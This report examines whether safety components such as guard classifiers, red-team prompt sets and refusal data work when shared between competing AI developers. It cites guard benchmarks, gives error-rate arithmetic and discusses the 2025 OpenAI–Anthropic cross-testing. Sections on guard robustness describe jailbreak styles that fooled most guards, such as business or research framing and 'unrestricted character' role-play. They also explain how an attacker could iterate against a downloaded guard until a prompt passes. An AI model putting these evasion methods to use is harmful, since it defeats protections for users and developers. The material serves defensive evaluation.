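# Can alignment and safety components be shared across competing AI developers?

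## What a safety component is and what it means for one to transfer

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also create tools and data to stop those models from causing harm. These include filters that screen messages for dangerous requests, test prompts that expose bad behaviour before release, and training examples that teach a model when to decline. A safety component is any such tool or dataset that a company could separate out and give to another developer. Although the companies compete, they face many of the same dangers, and some have released components for others to use. How well a component works on a competitor's model has to be tested, and it plausibly depends on what the component requires from the model it protects.

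### How a language model product is put together

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI model" as the program that turns inputs into outputs, and an "AI system" as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

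Work on the model begins with pre-training. The developer gathers and filters a very large amount of text and other data, then trains the model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The result is a base model, which has broad general knowledge but hasn't been specifically trained in how to answer people.

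That schooling comes in post-training, when the developer trains the base model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example requests with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the responses that people rate highly. Refusal training data, which is used at this stage, consists of requests the model should decline and requests it should help with, each with a suitable reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters", so a developer can't remove them from the trained model and pass them on as a separate part. A company that wants to share its refusal training can share the data, but the recipient then has to train its own model on it.

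The developer adds checks around the finished model. One filter may screen the user's message before it reaches the model, and another may screen the reply before it reaches the user. A monitor may track the model's internal calculations or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering. Before release, testers try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). All of these checks sometimes fail, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* favours layering them (defence-in-depth).

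A company can remove an outer layer of protection without retraining the underlying model, as a launch in June 2026 shows. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When they detect one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. The launch doesn't show whether the same layer would work on another developer's model.

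### Sorting components by what they touch

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report from a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, sorts openly available safety tools by the stage of work at which a developer needs them: data for tuning and evaluation, model tuning, filtering, evaluation, and monitoring after release. This is useful for choosing tools, but sorting components by which part of the model they have to access or change is more helpful for judging whether they can transfer.

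Many components work only with text. A guard classifier takes a prompt or a reply and labels it safe or unsafe under a written policy. A set of red-team prompts is a list of messages to send, with a way to grade the replies. Auditing tools such as Petri automate the sending and the grading. None of these components needs access to the model's internals. Every chat model takes in and produces text, so a developer can connect a text-only component to a rival's model about as easily as to its own.

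Refusal data is also a file of text and copies just as easily, but it has an effect only by changing a model's weights, so the recipient's base model matters. Base models differ in size and pre-training data, and developers combine the refusal data with different datasets in post-training. The same thousand examples could leave one model suitably careful and make another decline harmless questions about medicine or chemistry.

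Probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, are the component most closely tied to a particular model. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes while it processes text. A pattern that signals deception in one model may have a different numerical form in another, and the lists may differ in length. A recipient would normally have to retrain the probe on its own model, which requires access to that model's internals.

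This suggests the hypothesis that components transfer less well the further they reach into the model, so text-only components would transfer best, refusal data less well, and probes worst. Text-only components may do worse than this predicts. A classifier that a company developed on its own users' English messages may perform poorly on messages from a rival's users, who write in other languages or try other tricks, and test prompts that exploit one model's weaknesses may miss another's. Refusal data and probes may do better than predicted, because models trained on much the same internet text might be more alike than their separate origins suggest. Even though a text-only component will nearly always run on a competitor's model, only measurement can establish whether it helps there.

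### Two measures of success, and the arithmetic behind them

Suppose Company A builds a guard classifier and tests it on 1,000 messages from its own product, including 100 harmful ones. Company B then tests the classifier on 1,000 messages from its own product, also including 100 harmful ones, and compares it with its existing keyword filter. The figures are invented.

| | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Recall | Accuracy |
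|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's classifier at Company A | 90 | 10 | 20 | 880 | 90% | 97% |
| A's classifier at Company B | 75 | 25 | 45 | 855 | 75% | 93% |
| B's old keyword filter | 50 | 50 | 90 | 810 | 50% | 86% |

A false positive is a harmless message that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful message that it misses. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches. At Company B, A's classifier catches 75 out of 100, so its recall is 75%. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter labels correctly. The classifier correctly labels 75 harmful and 855 harmless messages out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 93%.

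Accuracy can be misleading when harmful messages are rare. A filter that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate on these messages, better than B's keyword filter, but its recall would be zero. Researchers therefore often report precision too, which is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. For A's classifier at Company B, precision is 75 out of 120, or 62.5%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high.

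Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. If only one message in a thousand at Company B were harmful, and the classifier still had 75% recall and flagged 5% of harmless messages, it would produce 75 correct flags and nearly 5,000 false ones per 100,000 messages. A component can therefore look much worse at a new company because a smaller share of the messages there is harmful.

Developers choose how to trade the two kinds of error against each other. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts justified and unjustified interventions together, so it doesn't measure recall or precision.

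The transfer gap is the loss that comes with the move:

transfer gap = score where the component was developed − score on the new model or data

In the example it is 4 percentage points of accuracy (97 minus 93) and 15 points of recall (90 minus 75). Uplift measures how much better off the recipient is:

uplift = recipient's score with the shared component − recipient's score with what it already had

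Company B gains 7 points of accuracy and 25 points of recall. The classifier has plainly deteriorated on the way over, and Company B would still be foolish to turn it down on these numbers. The opposite can happen as well. A component with no transfer gap at all brings no uplift to a company that already has something equally good. (In discussions of misuse, "uplift" usually has another meaning. The "uplift studies" that Casper and colleagues call for measure how much an AI model increases the abilities of a would-be attacker.)

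In practice, Company B could keep its old filter and add the new one. If it blocks whatever either filter flags, it will catch between 75 and 100 of the harmful messages and wrongly flag between 90 and 135 harmless ones, depending on how much the two filters' flags overlap. The uplift from adding a component can therefore differ considerably from the uplift from substituting it, and it can't be calculated from the two filters' separate scores alone.

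The other difficulty is that a transfer gap can have several causes. Company B's users may send harder messages, its model may phrase harmful replies in an unfamiliar way, or its policy may forbid different things. If 30 of the 45 false positives at Company B are messages that A's policy forbids and B's permits, the classifier has applied A's policy correctly to those 30, and a better classifier built for A's policy would flag them too. Using one fixed set of prompts for both models would remove the first cause. Accounting for the policy difference takes more work because someone has to relabel the messages under B's policy. François and colleagues found the same obstacle with safety datasets, which follow different lists of harms and need costly relabelling before a developer can combine them.

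### The reasons for sharing and against it

Economists use the idea of a public good to explain why companies might produce too little of something like safety. A public good is one that people cannot easily be kept from enjoying (it is non-excludable) and that one person can use without leaving less for others (it is non-rival), such as a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea to AI. A company that invests in safety pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others, so each company has a reason to wait for others to pay. The public good here is the lower risk of harm. A safety component is a means to that good, but because a company can keep it secret, the component itself is a club good, which is non-rival but excludable. The paper also distinguishes "single best-shot" problems, where one breakthrough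 can serve everybody, from "weakest link" problems, where the least careful participant sets the level of danger for all. Shared components have features of both, since one capable developer can build a good classifier, but an attacker can look for a model that lacks one.

Sharing safety components could save developers time. François and colleagues report that safety tools often duplicate one another and fail to work together, which slows development. This especially affects developers who build with openly downloadable models, because most models that companies serve through their own interfaces have some filtering built in. A shared component spares weaker developers from starting from scratch, and the public benefits if fewer products are released without protection. Casper and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete over aircraft but cooperate on aviation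 safety information and standards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that joint safety research could ease the competitive pressure on companies to cut corners. OpenAI provided a recent example of sharing in November 2026, when *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material and practical resources for developers.

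One argument against sharing is that companies want different things from their models, so one company's filter enforces rules another never chose. Attackers can also study a published classifier, and a rival may learn something commercially useful from it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is about states, but several of the dangers it lists also apply to companies: leaks of sensitive information, backdoors in jointly built infrastructure, and safety methods that also make a competitor's model more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. Blomquist and colleagues consider monitoring tools and testing protocols easier to separate from capabilities than alignment research is, which may make companies more willing to share text-only components, whether or not those transfer best. They also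 warn that a company may invest less in safety advances if it expects to give them away. If many products rely on the same component, an input that defeats it in one may defeat it in all of them.

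## Open guard classifiers, from Llama Guard to gpt-oss-safeguard

Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published guard classifiers that anyone, including competitors, can download. Guards are therefore a convenient first test of the hypothesis that text-only components transfer best. Researchers have found that guards performed much worse when the attacks, text format or policy differed from those their developers had prepared them for.

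### How a guard reaches a verdict, and what the product does with it

Most guards are language models. A developer takes a fairly small model, often with 1 to 9 billion weights, and trains it further to judge text instead of chatting. For each check, the guard receives one block of text containing an instruction, either a list of forbidden categories or a longer written policy, and the content to judge. An input guard gets only the user's message. An output guard gets both the message and the model's reply, because a reply such as "about twenty minutes should do it" means little without the question.

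Llama Guard labels text safe or unsafe and names any categories that the text violates. Because it is a language model, it computes a probability for each word it might write next, so a developer can also use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and set the threshold at which the product reacts.

The product's own software then decides what to do. If a user asks a shopping assistant how to build a pipe bomb, the input guard should return "unsafe" with a weapons category, and the software can send a standard refusal without passing the message to the main model. If a message gets through, the main model writes a reply and the output guard checks it before the user sees it. The software can also hold uncertain cases for a stronger model or a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out messages about biology and self-harm,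 which a slower guard called Safety Reasoner then examines under a detailed policy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing for the product.

None of these steps requires the main model's weights or activations, so a developer can replace the main model and keep the same guard. OpenAI warns that its gpt-oss-safeguard models work correctly only with input in the company's "harmony" format, but the recipient's software can apply that format whichever main model the guard protects.

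### From built-in categories to a policy the developer supplies

Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, and other developers followed with similar guards: ShieldGemma from Google, built on its Gemma models, Granite Guardian from IBM, WildGuard from the research institute Allen AI, and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba. Developers train these guards by collecting examples of safe and unsafe text, labeling them under a policy, and training the guard to reproduce the labels, so the guard has to infer the policy from the examples.

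Llama Guard only partly fits this description, because its prompt contains the list of categories and a developer can edit that list. But training has already shaped what the guard counts as hate speech, for example. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) groups Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard as guards whose predefined categories largely restrict what they treat as unsafe. A company that defines unsafe content differently would normally need to retrain the guard on new examples.

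OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, which it released in October 2025 in two sizes under a licence that allows commercial use. The larger has 117 billion weights and fits on a single high-end data-centre chip. A developer gives the guard a written policy along with the content, and the guard reasons through the policy before it returns a conclusion. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. A gaming forum could use the guard to find posts about cheating, a category that general-purpose guards are unlikely to include.

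OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well this works on the company's own test, in which each model received several policies at once and an item counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger guard scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI has not released. Because one error fails the whole item, accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores. For example, if each item carried five policies and the errors were independent, a guard that was right about 86% of the time on each policy would score 46%.

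The lead over GPT-5 is small, however, and comes from testing OpenAI's guard on OpenAI's policies. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to an open chatbot, GPT-5 did better, with an F1 score of 81.0% against 79.3% for the larger guard. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes too much time and computing to apply to everything on a large platform. A company with plenty of labelled data and a stable policy may therefore do better with its own ordinary classifier.

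Zhang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, provide a harder test from outside OpenAI. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each, then had people check a sample. The guard had to name exactly the rules a conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules each. The second level added exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user mentions a deadline. The third expressed similar rules in an invented vocabulary, so that models couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was exactly right in 38.6% of conversations at the first level, 2.0% at the second and 0.2% at the third. GPT-5.5, a later general-purpose model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%.

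Much of the guard's difficulty came from handling the whole policy at once. When the researchers presented one rule at a time, with its relevant exceptions and conditions, the guard's score at the second level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. A recipient could do the same with its own policy, but this would require many more calls to the guard. Even with one rule at a time, the guard scored only 8.0% on the invented vocabulary. Few real policies are that strange, but the result suggests that the guard applies familiar rules better than unfamiliar ones.

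### Young's test of ten guards

A company that adopts another developer's guard will use it on prompts the developer never saw. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to measure how guards handle unfamiliar prompts by running ten downloadable guards on 1,445 English prompts. Most came from published collections: harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) that people had shared online, and ordinary questions to a chatbot. The other 145 were new, and many presented a harmful request as corporate security testing or academic research.

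Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that benchmark contamination may explain the large drops. Developers train guards on internet data, and the benchmarks are also online, so a guard may have learned the test prompts or close copies of them. Its benchmark score would then overstate how well it handles new prompts. He acknowledges that his results can't prove this, since unfamiliar styles of attack could produce the same pattern.

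The two accuracy figures are also hard to compare because the sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. By the study's totals, 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passes almost everything therefore gets many answers right on the first set and very few on the second, even if it is equally bad at spotting harm in both. Recall, the share of harmful prompts a guard catches, avoids this problem. Young doesn't report recall separately for the two sets, but it can be estimated from his figures by assuming that each guard passes harmless prompts at the same rate in both.

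| Guard | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, published | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

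The mix of prompts explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3's 26-point fall in accuracy, because its recall was already poor and hardly changed. The mix explains very little of Qwen3Guard's fall. Qwen3Guard's recall on the harmful new prompts was at most 36%, and that assumes it misjudged all ten harmless ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 lost almost no recall, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts and misjudged about a third of the harmless ones. A recipient choosing only by the size of the transfer gap would pick it over Granite Guardian 3.3, which made far fewer mistakes on harmless prompts and caught nearly as many of the new attacks.

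The counts in Young's dataset table don't add up, which makes these estimates less reliable. The rows sum to 610 harmless prompts and 1,545 prompts overall, but the listed totals are 510 and 1,445. The reported accuracies fit the lower totals, so the table above uses those. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young wrote prompts in styles he expected to succeed.

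The guards did worst on the 28 business-framed prompts, getting an average of 96.8% wrong. One of these prompts asks what processes a company has for detecting subtle damage to its machinery, supposedly to test its defences. The error rate on the 47 research-framed prompts was 76.6%. At least seven of the ten guards failed on 291 prompts, mostly research-framed requests and role-play in which the user tells the model to become a character without restrictions. Only 145 prompts were new, so at least half of those 291 were older attacks from published collections. Any training the guards had on these older prompts hadn't helped them much.

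Some of the "errors" may come from differences in policy. In one of Young's new attacks, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A shop may well want its assistant to refuse, but the request breaks none of the usual rules about violence, hate or crime, so a guard that allows it has arguably applied its own policy correctly. A recipient that wants to block such requests would need a guard that accepts a custom policy.

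Young also found that NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 8B answered the prompt instead of judging it in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. When one prompt asked for a sample fake news article, Granite Guardian wrote it. Software that blocks a message only when it finds the word "unsafe" would let such a response through, so a recipient should treat any output without a readable verdict as a failure. The wording of the instructions can also affect accuracy. Across the seven instruction templates Young used, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by about one point.

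Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* that guards can fail on new prompts without contamination. They trained their own simple classifiers, which judge a prompt largely by how often certain words and letter sequences occur, so they could control exactly what the classifiers had seen. When training and test prompts came from the same nine collections, the best of these classifiers matched much larger models. When the researchers trained them on four collections and tested them on the other five, every one had an F1 score below 0.43. This shows that a change in the source of the attacks can be enough to make a guard fail. It doesn't show how much of Qwen3Guard's loss has the same cause, because guards built on language models should depend less on particular words.

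### Why two guards' scores are hard to compare

Llama Guard 3 missed most of Young's harmful prompts and allowed 97.3% of the harmless ones. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that it caught 96.1% of harmful inputs but allowed only 57.1% of harmless ones. A developer who read only one of these papers might therefore reject Llama Guard 3 as too lax or too strict, depending on the paper.

The mix of prompts can also change which guard looks better. Young found that the 1-billion-weight version of Llama Guard 3 was more accurate overall than the 8-billion one (59.9% against 48.4%), and suggested that small guards might generalise better. But the smaller version misclassified about 36% of harmless prompts, against 3% for the larger. Almost two-thirds of his prompts were harmful, which favours a guard that flags freely, so his ranking by overall accuracy is a poor guide for a recipient whose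 users are nearly all harmless. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guards on prompts, written-out reasoning and final replies, found that larger models within a family consistently detected more.

Another obstacle is that guards use different taxonomies, the lists of harms they look for. If one guard forbids unqualified medical advice and another has no such category, a request for a drug dose could be unsafe under the first policy and safe under the second. Whichever label testers choose, they penalise one guard for following its own rules. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, for which they built small classifiers that run on ordinary processors. They concluded that they couldn't score ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard directly against their own classifiers because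 the categories didn't correspond.

Translating between taxonomies loses information. The same researchers started from the 12 hazards in AILuminate, a standard from the industry consortium MLCommons, and grouped them into seven. Sexual content, sexual crimes and child sexual abuse material became one category, so a developer who sees a verdict in that category can't tell which of three very different problems the guard has found. Many testers reduce every taxonomy to "safe" and "unsafe", but the boundary between the two may still differ from guard to guard.

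Some replies are hard to classify even with an agreed list of hazards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) combines several automated judges to decide whether a model's reply to a jailbreak is hazardous. The chosen combination had the best balance of those tried, but it missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Trained people also disagreed about such replies. The benchmark therefore grades models relative to a fixed reference and doesn't treat the rates of unsafe replies as exact.

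### The same guard with a different model behind it

Young varied the guards and the prompts but did not include a main model. The main model matters to a company that borrows an output guard because the model writes the text that the guard judges. Models differ in how they refuse, how many warnings they add and how directly they answer, and a guard might learn to rely on these patterns.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested the same five guards on more than 54,000 replies from eight models. It studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a product looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. A guard should reach the same verdict on a reply whether or not it also sees harmless documents from Wikipedia. Adding such documents changed the output guards' verdicts in 8.4% of cases on average, and the rate depended on which model had written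 the reply. Replies from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest changes in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers had instructed to act as a guard, so no model's replies were easiest for every guard. These rates measure consistency and don't show how often the verdicts were correct.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on replies from four models under several kinds of attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The paper attributes this to a combination of unfamiliar models, text distorted by attacks, and subjects that are hard to judge. The sample makes the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary product, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, so it contains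 many harmless replies that look harmful. The paper also cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that guards' confidence became less reliable on replies from different models.

A medical experiment isolates the effect of the answering model more clearly, although its judges were general-purpose models rather than guards. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 both judged the same clinical replies for unsafe overconfidence. GPT-5.4-nano was stricter, but how much stricter depended on which model had written the reply. Its rate of unsafe verdicts was 54 percentage points higher than Claude's on replies from Gemini 3.5 Flash and less than 5 points higher on replies from Grok 4.3. Neither judge is a perfect standard, so the experiment can't show which was right. But a company that had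 compared the two judges only on Grok's replies would have had no warning that they disagreed so much on Gemini's.

The main model also affects how much protection a guard adds. *ChannelGuard* (2026) tested the same set of filters on systems of cooperating AI agents that ran on GPT-5, Qwen or Llama. One filter blocked all 30 attacks that tampered with a tool, whichever model the agents ran on. Another, which protects the agents' stored memory, blocked 20 attacks on GPT-5, 11 on Qwen and none on Llama. No attack of that kind succeeded on Llama, because the model itself rejected them. The paper calls this "borrowed safety". A developer who saw only the final result on Llama might credit the filter and wrongly expect it to protect a weaker model equally well.

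### Logs of what an agent did

Many products now let a model act as an agent that searches the web, runs programs or sends email over many steps. A guard for such a product may have to judge a trace, the log of the agent's actions and their results. The harm can be in one tool call among dozens that look routine, which is very different from the single questions and answers most guards were trained on.

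In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on ATBench, a set of agent traces. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion weights, had an F1 score of 85.2% on the prompts in a standard WildGuard test but 9.8% on ATBench, where Llama Guard 3 8B scored 7.3%. An F1 score that low means a guard catches very few of the unsafe cases or is nearly always wrong when it flags one. Guards made for one unusual format also did poorly on other formats. PolicyGuard 4B, for example, scored 87.6% on the policy violations it was built for and 7.1% on ATBench.

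To address this, they used a language model to rewrite each of 1,000 examples from public safety datasets as a conversation, an agent's log and a log from several agents. They then trained the small Qwen3Guard further on all the versions. The training rewards correct verdicts. It also pulls together the guard's internal representations of different versions of the same case, and pushes apart those of different cases, so that the format matters less. Finally, it discourages the guard from being more confident about one version than its performance on the others justifies.

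The result, UniGuard, scored 66.4% on ATBench, almost the same as the far larger GPT-5.2, and lost only about a third of a point on average on ordinary prompts and replies. When the researchers left out the step that pulls versions together, the ATBench score was 42.6%. The confidence training made little difference to F1, but without it UniGuard's calibration error, the typical distance between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 7.9 to 26.4 points. Calibration matters to any product that sends only uncertain cases for review.

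UniGuard is an example of successful sharing. Researchers at Monash University and an Australian defence research agency took an Alibaba guard that was nearly useless for a new purpose and used 1,000 base examples to make it competitive. They could do this only because Alibaba had published the weights. However, the new examples are synthetic, and real agents' logs may be messier.

A guard that accepts a custom policy may need less retraining. *SafePro* (2026) tested two guards on unsafe instructions for agents doing professional work. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, given a policy written for the test, detected 50.5% of them, while Qwen3Guard 8B, using its built-in categories, detected 10.9%. This is a large improvement for the effort of writing a policy, but gpt-oss-safeguard still missed about half of the unsafe instructions.

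### What lower recall does to a million messages

In a hypothetical example of such losses, a company receives one million messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its guard has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. A competitor with the same numbers of harmful and harmless messages adopts the guard, and recall falls to 60% because its users try different attacks.

| | Before the move | After the move |
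|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy | 97.99% | 97.96% |

Four times as many harmful messages get through, but accuracy changes by only 0.03 percentage points. A company that monitored only accuracy would probably not notice. Counting flags would not help much either, because their number falls by just 300 out of nearly 21,000. To discover the loss, the competitor would have to look for harmful messages among those the guard had passed.

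Whether it should adopt the guard anyway depends on the filter it already has. If it has none, the guard stops 600 harmful messages that would otherwise reach the model. If it has a filter with 70% recall and the same false alarm rate as the guard, switching to the guard would let 100 more harmful messages through.

False alarms are the other difficulty, because blocking every flagged message would turn away almost 20,000 harmless requests. The company could instead send the 20,580 flagged messages, about 2% of its traffic, to a slower and better guard. If that guard confirmed 95% of the harmful ones and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, the company would block 570 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones. It would still miss the 400 harmful messages that the first guard passed, because only flagged messages would reach the second. Majhi and colleagues observed this problem in their own pipeline,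 where simple first-stage classifiers confidently labelled 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources as harmless, so those attacks skipped the more capable stage.

### Attackers with a copy of the guard

An attacker who has a guard's published weights can run it on their own computer, try thousands of versions of a harmful request until one comes back "safe", and send only that version to the real product. Pham and colleagues warn that adversaries could use a guard like theirs to study its decision boundaries. Some of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a judge's score to improve the next attempt, and the paper cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which such optimisation made judges pass every harmful output. A company that keeps its guard private can at least notice repeated attempts and close the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful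 queries had often led to suspensions.

Secrecy also keeps out people who look for faults in order to report them. Young tested only downloadable guards, since the terms of commercial services restrict adversarial testing. The public therefore knows much more about Qwen3Guard's failures than about those of the private guards at OpenAI or Anthropic, which may or may not be better.

A recipient can retrain the guard, change its policy or add a private filter behind it, so that an attacker with a copy of the original is practising on a somewhat different system, although an attack may still carry over. Companies can also share one version and keep another, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner. The danger is greatest when many products use the same guard unaltered, because their errors are then correlated. A published guard still seems worth having for a small developer that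 would otherwise have none, since it will stop many of the people who haven't studied it.

### Whose idea of harm the guard enforces

A popular guard could also spread its maker's view of what people should be allowed to say, without anyone choosing this. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts, corrected some of the labels, and trained their small classifiers on the results. A company that adopts one of those classifiers inherits many of Meta's judgements, perhaps without knowing that Meta was involved.

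OpenAI answers that with gpt-oss-safeguard, "the developer always decides what policy to use". A written policy is also easier to dispute than a set of weights, because anyone can read what it prohibits. But many developers have neither the time nor the expertise to write one and are likely to use whatever policy comes with the guard.

OpenAI began to supply such defaults in March 2026 with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduced policies on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. The outside organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised on the policies, and OpenAI released them through ROOST, a group that promotes open safety tools. The policies are plain prompts and also work with other companies' reasoning models. OpenAI describes them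 as a starting point and urges developers to adapt them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media welcomed them as a "safety floor", because many developers had been starting from scratch.

A shared minimum standard is easy to defend for graphic violence but more contentious for romantic role-play between fictional teenagers. A school in one country may want a stricter rule than a publisher of young-adult fiction in another. Both can rewrite the default policy, but the publisher would probably need exceptions for literary context. Zhang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-safeguard's performance on exceptions collapsed unless they presented the rules one by one, so the guard may enforce a developer's modified policy less reliably than the default.

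## Red-team prompts reused on a rival's model, and the OpenAI and Anthropic exchange of 2025

A developer can run a rival's red-team prompts on its own model as easily as it can adopt a rival's guard. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. The tests were fairly easy to run, but the scores were hard to interpret, partly because many of OpenAI's prompts came from people attacking OpenAI's own models.

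### Making a red-team dataset and reusing it

Testers start from a list of things the model shouldn't do, such as explaining how to make a weapon or revealing confidential instructions. People then talk to the model and try to get it to do one of them, changing their approach when it refuses. A second language model can do this much faster by rewriting a failed prompt until some version succeeds. The testers save their attempts, and people or another model label each reply by whether the model misbehaved. The finished dataset may contain single prompts or chains of user messages.

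A company that borrows the dataset sends the prompts to its own model and collects new replies. The old labels describe a different model's replies, so the company also needs a grader for the new ones. It also needs a policy that defines a bad reply and software that sends the prompts in the format its model uses. Any of these can work less well on the new model, even if the prompts are identical.

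Reusing a chain of messages has a further problem, because the tester wrote the later messages in response to the first model's replies. When someone replays the chain on another model, a message may answer something that model never said. A real attacker would notice the mismatch and try something else.

### Public prompt sets, from 2022 to AILuminate

In 2022 Anthropic released nearly 39,000 conversations in which paid workers had tried to make its models misbehave. Two academic benchmarks followed in 2024. HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours and supplies automated methods for finding prompts that produce them, so a developer can run a new search on its own model instead of relying on prompts that worked on other models. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and keeps an archive of successful jailbreaks. Researchers still use these sets, though they are old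 by the field's standards. Anthropic named HarmBench as a public benchmark for jailbreaks in August 2026.

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, combined 46 tests, many of them from published collections, and ran them on more than 120 models from many developers. One model scored 99.3 for safety but refused one in three harmless requests, a problem that a company borrowing only harmful prompts would have missed. Developers can also catch a large drop in resistance to adversarial prompts without a new or secret test. When the researchers compared models that shared a base architecture, they found that one form of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) cut the score for this resistance from 56.9 to 2.6.

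Public prompts are vulnerable to the contamination that Young suspected in his study of guards. AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, addresses this by keeping its official test prompts secret and publishing a separate practice set. It grades each product against reference models. MLCommons followed it with the jailbreak benchmark in 2026.

AILuminate keeps its official prompts secret, so a company can compare its grade with its competitors' grades but can't study the exact prompts its model failed. The practice set gives developers prompts they can study, with the usual risk that a developer improves on those and little else.

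### What the two companies agreed to do

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested only models that the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. Both o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models could do this or answer directly. OpenAI (2025) ran all its tests on Claude through a public API, which lets outside software send messages to a model.

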